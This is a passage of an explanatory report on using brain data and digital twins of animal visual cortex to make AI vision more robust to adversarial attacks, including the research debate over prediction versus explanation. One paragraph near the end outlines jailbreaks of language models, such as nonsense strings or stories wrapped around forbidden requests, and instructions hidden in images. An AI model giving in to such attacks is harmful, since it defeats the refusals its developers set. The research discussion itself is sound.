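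The derivation assumes that the core already supplies the right features. If it doesn't, more recording from the neuron can't make up for it. Some V1 neurons, for example, respond to an edge even if it moves slightly. A core that passes on only the brightness of each pixel will never allow a weighted sum to reproduce that behaviour. In simulations, Mineault and colleagues found that a wrong core both lowers the highest score a twin can reach and delays its progress towards it:

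$$\text{FEVE} = R^2_{\text{core}}\;\sigma\big(a \log t + b \log R^2_{\text{core}} + c\big)$$

Here $R^2_{\text{core}}$ is the core's ceiling, the score its readouts would approach with unlimited recording. If the ceiling is 0.6, no neuron's twin will exceed 0.6 however long the session lasts. The ceiling itself rises as researchers train the core on more data:

$$R^2_{\text{core}} = \sigma\big(a_{\text{core}} \log(t \cdot n) + c_{\text{core}}\big)$$

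where $n$ is the number of neurons. Mineault and colleagues fitted these equations to mouse V1 results that Lurz and colleagues had published in 2021, and found a slope of 1.13 for the readout and only 0.15 for the core.

The two slopes imply very different data requirements. When a curve is at 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is zero. Ten times more data adds the slope times $\ln 10$ (about 2.30) to that expression. This raises the readout from 0.5 to 0.93 (the expression becomes 2.60) but the core only to 0.59 (the expression becomes 0.35).

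| | Slope | Value after ten times more data | Data needed to go from 0.5 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1.13 | 0.93 | 3.4 times as much |
| Core | 0.15 | 0.59 | About 10,000 times as much |

No single animal could provide ten thousand times more recording, but the amount of data in the core's equation is recording time multiplied by neurons, which can be pooled across sessions and animals. Researchers can therefore train a core once on data from many animals, then record briefly from each new animal to fit its readouts. On this basis, Mineault and colleagues tentatively conclude that two to three hours of recording per animal should be enough for good models of visual neurons in mice and macaques, though they leave open whether higher areas need more.

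The figure of 10,000 illustrates how slowly the core improves, but it is too uncertain to use for planning. It comes from extrapolating a formula with five fitted constants far beyond the data of one study. A better network design could also change the slope.

### A mouse twin trained on many animals

*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of pooling so far in mouse vision. Andreas Tolias, a co-author of the roadmap, also worked on this study. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice. They trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural film, recorded from about 66,000 neurons in six visual areas of eight of the mice.

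Wang and colleagues' network has two parts besides the core and readout. One uses eye tracking to work out how the screen looked from the mouse's position, and the other uses running speed and pupil size to estimate the animal's state. Removing either part reduced accuracy by less than 3%. Replacing squared error with a loss suited to spike counts had a larger effect, improving accuracy by 9.6%. When they trained the network on the recordings used for the previous best model of this kind, it predicted responses 25% to 46% more accurately than that model. However, they attribute most of their final performance to the size of the dataset.

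Next they froze the core and reused it in twins of four new mice, with 8,000 to 10,000 recorded neurons each. They fitted only the remaining parts of each twin, using 4 to 76 minutes of film per mouse. For comparison, they trained complete twins from scratch on the same recordings. The pooled core was trained on roughly ten times as much data as the longest of these single-mouse sessions provided, measured in neurons multiplied by minutes.

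Each twin's score was the correlation between its predicted responses and the recorded ones, divided by the highest correlation possible given the noise. On film not used in training, twins with the pooled core scored above 0.65 for all four mice with less than 30 minutes of recording, while twins trained from scratch needed more than 60 minutes.

Wang and colleagues also tested the twins, which had learned only from natural film, on still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of dots drifting in a common direction. The twins with the pooled core predicted responses to all of these better than the others did. For the striped patches, they reached a correlation of 0.55 after 16 minutes of recording, while the others needed more than an hour (76 minutes, according to Mineault and colleagues).

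The twin has therefore learned something about the visual cortex that holds beyond natural film. This robustness is mild, because neurons respond to striped patches and moving dots in orderly ways, which is why vision scientists have used them for decades. Adversarial images are a harder test because they are designed to make a network fail.

The twin also leaves much unexplained. Squaring its correlation of 0.65, as Mineault and colleagues did when they combined studies, gives a FEVE of about 0.42, while a FEVE of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89. The comparison is a little unfair because responses to film are harder to predict than responses to photographs, since the model has to account for timing. Even so, the twin is well short of the level on which the roadmap's recording times are based.

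Wang and colleagues also compared about 30,000 neurons in three mice with their simulated counterparts to check whether they preferred edges at the same angles. Among the 11% with the strongest preference for a certain angle, the recorded and simulated preferred angles typically differed by 4 degrees. Under a looser criterion that included 43% of the neurons, the typical difference was 7 degrees.

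### Newer twins of monkeys and people

For AI safety, a macaque twin would be more useful than a mouse twin because macaque vision is much closer to human vision. Researchers have built twins of macaque V1 and V4, but the projected recording time rises to 26 hours for V4. Monkey and human visual areas are also organised differently, so even an excellent macaque twin would only approximate human vision.

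Researchers can rarely implant electrodes in the human visual cortex, so models of human cortex depend mostly on fMRI. The best known recent example is TRIBE v2, which Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes as a "digital twin of human neural activity". Meta released the model and its code in March 2026, and lists better AI systems among the intended uses.

The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* describes a model that first passes text, sound and video through three existing Meta networks, one for each type of input. Another network combines their outputs, and a final layer specific to each person converts the result into predicted activity in 70,000 small cubes of brain. Meta trained the model on more than 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 people. Its predecessor, which was trained on four people and covered 1,000 cubes, beat 263 other teams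 in a 2025 brain-prediction competition.

TRIBE v2 predicted a group's average response better than most individual members' scans did. In the dataset with the cleanest scans, its correlation with the group average was twice the median person's. The model's correlation there was only about 0.4, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*. A single person's scan is a weak benchmark, because heartbeat, head movement and the scanner itself add noise. The model also reproduced classic experiments in simulation, identifying regions that respond to faces or to written words. Its accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data.

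Wang and colleagues trained the core of their mouse twin on recordings of neurons, so its features come from the mouse. TRIBE v2 instead starts with features from networks that Meta trained on text, sound and video, and uses brain data mainly to learn how to combine them and where to place them in the brain. If those networks rely on non-robust features, TRIBE v2 probably inherits some of them. It is therefore a doubtful source of any robustness that AI systems lack.

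fMRI adds a difficulty of its own, since each cube averages over so many neurons that very different models can fit the data equally well. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a core on single neurons in macaques and then fine-tuning it on non-invasive recordings from people. They think hearing may be an easier place to obtain human data directly, because engineers who build speech implants for paralysed patients already record from related areas.

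In 2026 Meta, Neuralink, Stanford University (home of the Enigma Project) and others released or began building large predictive models of mouse or human brains. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that these models will keep getting more accurate with more data, as language models have, according to The Transmitter. Another essay in The Transmitter credits the first successes to three decades of shared infrastructure, including common data formats. Without it, researchers would struggle to combine the recordings from different laboratories that the slow-learning core needs.

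### How a twin could make AI safer

An accurate twin could help in two main ways. The more direct is for engineers to copy its representation, either by training an image-recognition network to match the activity inside the twin's core or by building a recogniser on top of the core itself. Unlike raw recordings, a twin gives noise-free responses to as many pictures as the engineers want. Experiments have not yet settled whether copying the representation also transfers robustness.

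The alternative is to study the twin itself. Researchers can switch off a chosen set of neurons in the network, show it a million pictures and then restore it to its original state, which they can't do with a monkey. If they found out how the visual system keeps its representation of a dog stable when the pixels change, they could build the same principle into AI systems without using any brain data. Engineers may prefer this, since a principle is easier to apply to large systems than a dataset of mouse responses is.

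Mineault and colleagues mention that digital twins could also predict how people will perceive things. A household robot with a good model of human vision could predict that someone coming in from bright sunlight won't see the box it left in the hall.

All of this depends on the twin representing the world as the brain does. Researchers train a twin only to predict neural responses, and a network could do that by some other method. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, predicted the positions of the planets quite well with the Earth at the centre. If the twin does use another method, features copied from it would work where people had checked them but could fail elsewhere.

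In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined how closely the mouse twin's internal responses resemble those of the real visual system. They showed the twin drifting stripes and other moving patterns, then compared the responses of its artificial neurons with recordings from mouse retina and V1. In its early layers they found a group of units that responded strongly to every stimulus and had no counterpart in the retina. A later stage of the core, whose connections carry information forward in time, came closest to biology, separating different movements in much the same way as real neurons.

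The readout also differed from biology. It matched the recorded neurons by combining many specialised features, each with nearly uniform responses, whereas the responses of real cells of one type vary. This finding is also relevant to the scaling laws, because a readout with enough specialised features can raise the score without making the core more like a brain. Bertram and colleagues call the model a "partial digital twin" and suggest adding connections through time to the early layers and restricting the features available to the readout.

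The mouse twin contains four separately adjusted versions of its core and readout and averages their predictions, as Wang, Fahey and colleagues explained in a 2026 *Author Correction*. The correction leaves the results unchanged, but anyone hoping to learn from the twin how the visual system works has four cores to examine, and they may not all work in the same way.

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar, at York University in Canada, found a related problem in image-recognition networks, which neuroscientists often use as models of the visual system. They recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area important for recognising objects, while the animals viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. The networks predicted the neurons' responses reasonably well. But when the researchers used the neurons to predict the networks' internal features, many of the features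 could not be predicted, as Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) reports. Each monkey's neurons did predict the other's, so the method itself did not cause the failure.

Making the networks larger, or optimising them for a single task, improved their predictions of neural activity but worsened predictions in the reverse direction, from neurons to network features. The features that matched the neurons were also better at predicting how people and monkeys performed on the tasks. The unmatched features are an obvious place to look for the non-robust patterns that adversarial attacks exploit, although Muzellec and Kar's result does not establish that link. Their test applies to networks trained on images, so researchers would have to repeat it on twins trained directly on neurons. The test would be easy to add to the usual scores. WAM's *Study finds AI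 processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) reports that the researchers want tools to identify which features correspond to real neural activity.

### The dispute over prediction and explanation

In November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate on predictive brain models between Patrick Mineault, who led the roadmap, and Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist who had reviewed its draft. According to The Transmitter, they argued over whether accurate predictions can lead to an explanation of the brain, and whether that explanation must include the body. They planned a live session at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting four days later.

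Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London, says of predictive models in IBM Think's *The brain in the machine* that "by construction, they cannot advance our understanding of the brain". Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks a central misconception is confusing the ability to predict with the ability to understand.

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, makes the more practical objection that researchers don't yet understand the networks either. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," she told The Brown Daily Herald (2026). Serre and Pavlick (2025) ask in *From Prediction to Understanding* whether these models will transform brain science.

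An essay in The Transmitter gives an example of the kind of compact explanation that sceptics think digital twins lack. Psychologists developed a model of decision-making to account for behaviour in perception experiments, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. The model later explained why single neurons in the parietal cortex gradually increase their firing before a decision. A network that had only memorised inputs and outputs could not have been extended from behaviour to neurons in this way.

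Other researchers see the models as instruments. According to IBM Think, Takuya Ito of IBM Research compares them to a new imaging technology, and his colleague Stanislaw Wozniak values them for finding patterns in more data than people can search. Biologists have learned a great deal from microscopes, even though a microscope doesn't explain a cell. Twins are also less of a black box than brains, because researchers can measure and alter every unit in a twin.

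The mouse study supports this view to some extent. Each neuron's readout consists of 512 weights, which Wang and colleagues treated as a barcode for the neuron's function. They applied the pooled core to a mouse whose cortical wiring the MICrONS project later mapped, and used the barcodes to predict anatomical facts that the network had not been given. They predicted a neuron's visual area with 68% accuracy (chance is 25%) and its cell type, out of eleven, with 32% accuracy (chance is 9%). These results count against Friston's claim that such models can't advance understanding at all. But they show only that function and anatomy are related, and don't explain why a cell of a given shape has a particular function.

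An essay in The Transmitter compares the models' success across animals with learning a language. A chatbot can learn from millions of authors because they share an alphabet and a grammar, and a model core that transfers between mice suggests that their brains share something similar. Neuroscientists would still have to work out what the shared elements are, and the essay's title leaves open how much the models might teach them.

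Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, takes a position between the two. She accepts that nobody built these systems to explain the brain, but proposes that researchers deliberately alter them to see what changes, as biologists do with laboratory animals. Geneticists, for example, developed much of their theory of inheritance by breeding fruit flies. The same approach suits twins. Researchers can design a picture that a twin predicts will strongly excite a certain neuron, then show it to the animal and see whether the neuron fires. Wang and colleagues present this back-and-forth between simulation and animal as a main purpose of such models.

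Friston's and Pavlick's objections apply mainly to attempts to extract a principle from a twin. Muzellec and Kar's result is the greater worry for copying representations, because a copied representation helps only if its features stay reliable under attack. In both cases, the most convincing evidence would come from engineering. If a network built with an idea from inside a twin, but never trained on neural data, withstood attacks better than the best existing defences, few people would care whether the idea counted as an explanation.

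The debate's other question, about the body, is harder for current twins to answer. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that brains evolved together with bodies and that models should reflect this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their twin covers only part of the mouse visual system during passive viewing. Removing eye position or running speed from their model had a small effect, but this is weak evidence that the body matters little for vision. The mice had their heads fixed and nothing to do except watch a screen, so the result reveals little about how the same neurons behave when a mouse chases a cricket or escapes from an owl.

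## Making AI vision robust with brain data

The most direct way to use a digital twin for AI safety is to train an image-recognition network to respond to pictures as the brain does. Mineault and colleagues call this neural data augmentation. The network learns to label pictures, but its loss function has an extra term that pushes its internal activity towards recorded brain activity. Networks trained this way usually handle altered pictures better than ordinary networks. Adversarial training, the standard defence, still protects networks far better against the attacks they were trained on.

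### Adding brain activity to the loss function

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. They then trained a network with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second penalises the network for organising pictures differently from the mouse, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty. If $\alpha$ is zero, the network is an ordinary classifier.

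A network has no unit that corresponds to a particular neuron, so Li and colleagues compared relations between pictures instead. They treated the responses of all the recorded neurons to picture $i$ as one long list of numbers, subtracted the average response to all pictures, and rescaled the list to length 1 to get $e_i$. The similarity of two pictures is then

$$S_{ij} = e_i \cdot e_j$$

This is 1 when two pictures produce the same pattern of activity, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and negative when they are opposed. The same calculation on the network's internal features gives a second similarity for the same pair, and the penalty grows with the gap between the two:

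$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{network}} - \operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{neural}}\right]^2$$

The arctanh function stretches the ends of the similarity scale, so a gap between 0.90 and 0.95 counts much more than one between 0.10 and 0.15. If a mouse's neurons respond to two photographs with a similarity of 0.6 and the network's similarity is 0.2, training adjusts the network's weights to bring its similarity closer to 0.6 while keeping its image labels correct.

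The raw recordings were too noisy to use directly. The mice saw most pictures only once, and similarities from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with those averaged over repeated showings. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small predictive model of the neurons, an early digital twin, and calculated the similarities from its predictions, which raised the correlation to 0.73. Networks trained on the raw similarities did not gain the same resistance to noise as those trained on the model's similarities.

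Some other teams instead score how well the network predicts the neurons' responses through a readout like a digital twin's. Li and colleagues consider their own method stricter, because a readout can predict the neurons correctly despite many distortions in the network's representation.

### Why ordinary pictures might protect against altered ones

The animals in these experiments saw only ordinary pictures, so it is not obvious why their data should help a network resist altered ones. One explanation is that labels contain very little information. A network trained to predict the label "dog" can use any pattern that predicts dogs, including the non-robust patterns that attackers exploit. Brain data add many more constraints, since 5,000 pictures form about 12.5 million pairs, each with a similarity for the network to match. If the visual system relies on robust features, the easiest way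 for a network to match all those similarities is to use the same features. Mineault and colleagues describe this as making the network follow the brain's strategy as well as its answers.

However, a network could match the brain on ordinary pictures but differ from it on altered ones, because its training includes no brain responses to altered pictures. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that no theory explains why the method works.

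### The four studies in the roadmap

The roadmap's evidence comes from Li and colleagues' mouse study and three studies of macaques. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) built knowledge of V1 into the network's design. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to label pictures and predict V1 neurons at the same time. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) aligned a network's representations with those in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), late in the visual pathway. Tolias, who co-wrote the roadmap, worked on the mouse study and on Safarani and colleagues' study.

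| Study | Brain data | Test | Accuracy gain over an undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Mouse V1: 8,000 neurons, 5,100 photographs | Random noise | 12.9% to 22.5% |
| Dapello and colleagues, 2020 | Macaque V1: 102 neurons, 450 textures and noise patterns | Strong adversarial attack | 18.1% to 37.1% |
| Safarani and colleagues | Macaque V1: 458 neurons, 24,075 photographs | 14 common kinds of image damage | 9.0% |
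| Dapello and colleagues, 2023 | Macaque IT: 188 neurons, 2,880 pictures of objects | Weak adversarial attacks | 9.6% to 20.9% |

The gains cannot be compared with one another because the teams used different networks, images and attack strengths. Two of the rows involve no attacker, only random noise or image damage such as blur, which networks withstand more easily than changes calculated to cause an error. All the gains are measured against networks with no defence, a weak baseline for a safety method. Mineault and colleagues consider the comparison with robust networks more relevant to AI safety, and found that most studies had not made it.

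Li and colleagues compared a network trained with mouse brain data to an undefended network and the leading adversarially trained network. For each, they measured the smallest change per pixel that would fool it, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and took the median over 1,000 pictures. The median was 0.0025 for the undefended network, 0.0034 for the mouse network and 0.029 for the adversarially trained network, more than eight times the mouse network's figure. Another network, trained on a scrambled similarity matrix, reached 0.0030, so more than half of the mouse network's small gain over the undefended network came from having any extra term in the loss, whether or not it described what a mouse sees.

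Li and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and overfits to the kind of image change used in training, whereas mouse brain data helped against several kinds. This is the strongest argument for brain data in AI safety, since nobody can list in advance every way an input might be corrupted.

Safarani and colleagues tested the idea on damaged pictures that their network had not seen in training. It did better than an ordinary network on 9 of 14 kinds of damage, mostly noise, blur and digital distortion, but not on weather effects. Scrambled neural data gave no benefit. In another test, they trained part of a network on damaged pictures, used it to generate artificial "neural" responses to clean pictures, and trained a new network on those responses. The new network became almost as robust, although it had seen only clean pictures. Robustness can therefore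 be transferred through responses to clean pictures, at least between artificial networks of similar design.

The 2020 study by Dapello and colleagues replaced the first part of a network with a fixed simulation of V1 instead of adding a loss term. The simulation combined edge filters, models of two classic types of V1 cell, and random variation like that of real neurons. On a benchmark that mixed adversarial attacks with ordinary image damage, the modified networks beat the unmodified ones by 18% and the best existing methods by 3%. This is the closest any of the four studies came to outperforming established defences, but a mixed average can favour a method that is moderately good at everything over one that is excellent against attacks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) extended the simulation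 to stages of vision before the cortex.

In the 2023 study, Dapello and colleagues recorded from six macaques and produced many networks that resembled IT to different degrees. Networks that resembled IT more closely resisted attacks better and made mistakes more like people's. A more serious limit was that these benefits carried over to pictures of a different style, but not to kinds of object outside the set the monkeys had seen. This matters for systems such as self-driving cars, which will encounter objects that have not been used in monkey experiments. The result also suggests that the networks learned robust representations of particular objects rather than a general method of seeing robustly.

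### The teacher-student simulation

Adversarial training attacks the network while it learns. At each step the engineers calculate the worst small change $\delta_i$ to each training picture $x_i$, then adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered picture correctly:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

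The limit $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. Calculating the attacks multiplies the cost of training.

Mineault and colleagues ran a simulation, with a robust artificial network in place of the brain, to find out how much neural data could add to this method. They trained this "teacher" adversarially on MNIST-1D, a synthetic task in which each example is a digit encoded as 40 numbers. Student networks of the same design then learned from the teacher in several ways. Some learned only its labels. Others also had to match the similarities between the teacher's internal responses to clean examples, which is the artificial equivalent of neural data augmentation.

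With the smallest training set, of 5,000 examples, the students had these accuracies under the same attack:

| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 45% |
| Labels and the teacher's internal activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Matching the teacher's activity closed about three-quarters of the gap between plain and adversarial training without showing the student any adversarial examples. Li and colleagues had suggested combining brain data with adversarial training, but in the simulation the combination beat adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that roughly doubling the computing used for adversarial training could produce the same improvement.

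The next experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and added random noise to the teacher's activity to imitate imperfect recordings. The noise was at most 10% of the size of the activity, but it shrank the benefit and eventually eliminated it. Living neurons are usually much noisier than this, so a twin that cleans up the data is almost necessary.

Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". The student networks had advantages that no laboratory could match, including a teacher with the same design and noise-free responses to as many examples as they needed, but they still did worse than adversarially trained networks. An engineer who can buy more computing has little reason to set up a laboratory to record from monkeys for a gain of one percentage point.

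In one respect, though, the simulation underestimates how much copying a brain might help. The teacher got its robustness from adversarial training, so its students could learn little beyond what adversarial training provides. Copying a brain could add much more if the brain's robustness is of a different and better kind. Mineault and colleagues also noted that nobody had tried the simplest experiment, which is to train a network on a large scale only to imitate neural data and then attack it.

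### Are brains more robust than the best networks?

People still recognise altered pictures better than machines do, which leaves a gap that brain data could fill. According to the roadmap, the most robust networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its hundred-category counterpart, took about as much computing to train as GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and still did worse than people. Reaching human level on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, would take several orders of magnitude more computing than training GPT-4 did. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the gains from more training data level off, and that selecting the data carefully and using larger models matter more.

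But attacks on single neurons gave a less encouraging result. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a method for finding small changes to a picture that disturb individual recording sites in macaque IT. The sites were not clearly more stable than the units of an adversarially trained network. If they are no more stable, copying IT neuron by neuron would not make a network more robust than adversarial training already does.

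A monkey may still see reliably with unreliable neurons, because it can draw on a very large number of them and an attack on one site need not disturb the others. If so, the robustness comes from how the brain combines neurons, and the similarity score, which uses whole populations, is a better target than single cells. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial pictures can also mislead humans who see them only briefly.

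Mineault and colleagues consider the lack of recorded responses to adversarial pictures a bottleneck. They propose measuring these responses in a closed loop, where each response determines the next picture, and running large online experiments to map which changes people can tolerate. A digital twin trained only on clean pictures can't replace these measurements, because it is a neural network that attackers can probably fool.

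Adversarially trained networks may help researchers design such experiments. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used them to calculate small changes to a picture that should alter the response of a chosen brain region. The changes made visual sense, matched what the region is known to respond to, and had similar effects in other models. Researchers could not expect such meaningful changes from ordinary networks. Experimenters still have to test the predicted effects on living subjects.

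Making networks more robust also seems to make them more like V1, even without any brain data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found that adversarially trained networks predicted macaque neurons better than undefended ones. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* found that, across many networks, resistance to adversarial attacks was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network matched neurons on naturalistic images.

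The results differ for later areas of the visual pathway. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks from RobustBench, a public benchmark of adversarial defences, and found that they were no closer to macaque V4 and IT than ordinary networks were. Adversarial training had made them less like ordinary networks, but not more like the brain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a related claim about how networks sort objects. Brain data may therefore still have something to add, since the best defended networks lack something that the later visual areas have, but these findings don't show whether it would make the networks more robust.

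### Newer brain-guided networks

Li and colleagues had predicted that later visual areas would be more useful than V1. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this with human fMRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset. They built a predictor for each of seven areas along the pathway for recognising objects, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), and used each to guide a separate network as it learned to label ImageNet photographs. Resistance to attack increased along the pathway, with guidance from V1 and V2 helping least and TO most. Guidance from an untrained predictor, or from responses to the wrong pictures, did not help.

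The order of the seven areas stayed the same under several kinds of attack and when the team reused the networks to write captions for pictures. It was also the same on CIFAR-100, which has much smaller pictures, but the benefit was smaller. Guided networks also relied more on shape. When Shao and colleagues gave a picture of a llama the texture of broccoli, ordinary networks mostly classified it as broccoli, while networks guided by later areas shifted towards "llama", the answer people give. Networks smoothed by a standard mathematical penalty shifted much less. This is good evidence that something specific to the later visual areas matters, and that scans can capture it even though they average over many neurons at each point.

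If researchers knew what makes brain-guided networks more robust, engineers could build it in without brain data. One candidate was a preference for coarse over fine detail. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found that the more robust guided networks relied more on coarse detail and on a band of medium detail that people need to recognise objects. Reliance on the medium band correlated with robustness at 0.98. But training networks directly to favour that band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring coarse detail helped a little, even though it changed the networks' preferences far more than brain guidance had. The preferences are therefore probably a by-product of brain-like representations, and the cause of the robustness remains unknown.

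Similarities calculated from pixels may be a cheaper substitute for V1 brain data. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.83 between the V1 similarities from Li and colleagues' model and similarities calculated directly from the pixels of the same pictures. If the pixel version protects networks about as well, the mouse data mostly contributed a rough measure of how alike two pictures look.

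Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, expected better results from matching a network to V1, V4 and IT together. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100 and tested it on 19 kinds of image damage, using three ways of scoring the match. The best scoring method reliably improved accuracy on only four kinds: contrast, saturation, fog and frost. Another method, which earlier researchers had used successfully, produced no reliable improvement. The network was weak, with about 45% accuracy on undamaged images, and the neural data came from only a few hundred recording sites. The benefit of matching depends heavily on details of the set-up.

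Their control experiment also shows that the usual comparison between real and scrambled neural data can mislead. When they used the score that gave no improvement over the ordinary network, scrambling the data made the network much worse. A researcher who compared only real and scrambled data would have concluded that real data helped, when it only did less harm. A brain-guided network needs to beat both the scrambled version and the best network without brain data.

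As of late 2026, no brain-guided network appears to have beaten a strong adversarially trained one against the attacks that adversarial training targets. Engineers are also improving adversarial training with artificial teachers. In *AdaGAT* (2025), a guide network learns alongside the network it protects and supplies its training targets. Such a guide can respond to every new adversarial image as soon as the computer generates it, which a monkey can't do. This gives artificial teachers a lasting practical advantage unless brain data contains useful information that they lack.

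### Attacks on language models

None of these experiments tested attacks on text, and the method does not transfer easily. With pictures, a safe response is simple to define because a change too small for people to notice should not alter the label. Attacks on language models are often visible, such as a string of nonsense added to a forbidden request or a story wrapped around it, and they succeed if the model does what its developers trained it to refuse. A robust model would have to recognise the request beneath the wording, which depends more on understanding intentions than on stable perception. Mouse and monkey recordings offer no direct guidance on this, so the data would have to come from people, as in attempts to tune language models on human brain signals.

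This work is most relevant to language models that accept images, as many now do, because an attacker can hide an instruction or a disturbance in an image. In Shao and colleagues' captioning test, the guided networks kept their advantage when they supplied the visual features for a program that writes text. A more robust visual component could make attacks through images harder, but it would not prevent attacks through text.

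## Whole-animal models and large-scale recording programs

The roadmap's second proposal is the embodied digital twin, a model of a whole animal's brain activity, body and behaviour that would run in a virtual world. Unlike a model of the visual cortex alone, it could show how the animal decides what to do as well as how it sees. Researchers would learn the patterns of brain activity from recordings instead of rebuilding every circuit from a wiring map. Mineault and colleagues hope that an accurate twin would share some of the animal's safety-relevant habits, such as caution when exploring.

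### How an embodied digital twin works

The twin has two parts that run in a loop. A trained network predicts the next moment of brain activity and the next commands to the muscles. A physics simulator then calculates how the body moves and what the senses receive as a result:

$$(a_{t+1},\, m_{t+1}) = f(a_{\le t},\, s_{\le t}), \qquad (b_{t+1},\, s_{t+1}) = g(b_t,\, m_{t+1})$$

Here $a$ is brain activity, $m$ the muscle commands, $s$ the sensory input, and $b$ the state of the body and its surroundings. The subscript $\le t$ means everything up to time $t$. Researchers train $f$ on recordings and write $g$ from the laws of mechanics. The trained network works much like a language model, which predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Unlike a language model, which can run on text alone, a brain model needs a simulated body to calculate how the view changes when the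 animal turns its head.

To simulate a fruit fly, researchers first scan a real one, turn the scan into a jointed three-dimensional model of the body, and load it into a physics simulator. Then they place virtual cameras where the eyes are. A more detailed version copies the hexagonal grid of the fly's compound eye, and a still more detailed one attaches a digital twin of the eye. Smell is much harder to simulate, which is a serious gap because flies find food by smell.

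Next, researchers film living flies with several cameras. Software locates each leg in every frame, and the researchers move the virtual fly to match. The virtual fly's view then gives them an approximate record of what the real fly saw, which they could not have measured directly. If they have also recorded the fly's neurons, they can train the network on sight, brain activity and movement together.

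Finally, the network takes control of the virtual body. The recordings won't cover every situation a fly could meet, so researchers keep training the network in the virtual world, either by giving it more behaviour to imitate or by rewarding it for completing tasks. Mineault and colleagues compare this to how developers turn a network that predicts text into a chatbot.

Several groups have built parts of a whole-animal model of a fly. One used reinforcement learning to train a virtual fly to find its way through a valley. Others have reconstructed what real flies saw, or simulated the fly's nervous system directly from its wiring.

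Work on rats has gone further in linking body and brain. Merel and colleagues trained a virtual rat by reinforcement learning and obtained varied, lifelike behaviour. Aldarondo and colleagues then trained a network to make a more advanced virtual rat imitate the movements of real ones, and the network's internal activity closely resembled activity in the real rats' movement circuits. This suggests that learning to control a body and copy real movements leads a network towards brain-like solutions even without neural data. It also raises the possibility that neural recordings add too little to justify their cost.

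### What the recordings leave out

To model a mouse or a monkey, researchers would have to combine partial recordings from many individuals. The number of neurons they need to record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, because neurons that always rise and fall together are largely redundant. Using published recordings, Mineault and colleagues estimated about 30 patterns in *C. elegans*, a tenth of its neuron count, and hundreds in larval zebrafish, less than 0.1% of its neuron count. Their estimates for mice ranged from about 10,000 to about a million, so the amount of recording needed to model a mouse is very uncertain.

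Combining the recordings may also be difficult. A whole-animal model needs brain-wide recordings across many behaviours, but according to The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work*, most results so far come from a single brain region, and researchers don't yet know whether they can integrate recordings of that breadth.

Passive recordings can also make correlation look like causation. Suppose two neurons always fire together because a third drives both. A network could learn to predict the second from the first, but its predictions would be wrong whenever something silenced only the first. To identify causes, researchers have stimulated neurons throughout the nervous system of *C. elegans* and measured the responses. Doing the same in a mouse would be far harder.

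### How to judge a virtual animal

The strictest standard comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. Given the state of the brain and body at time $T_0$, the simulation $\hat x$ must stay within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the real animal's state $x$ at every later time:

$$\|\hat x(t) - x(t)\| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > T_0$$

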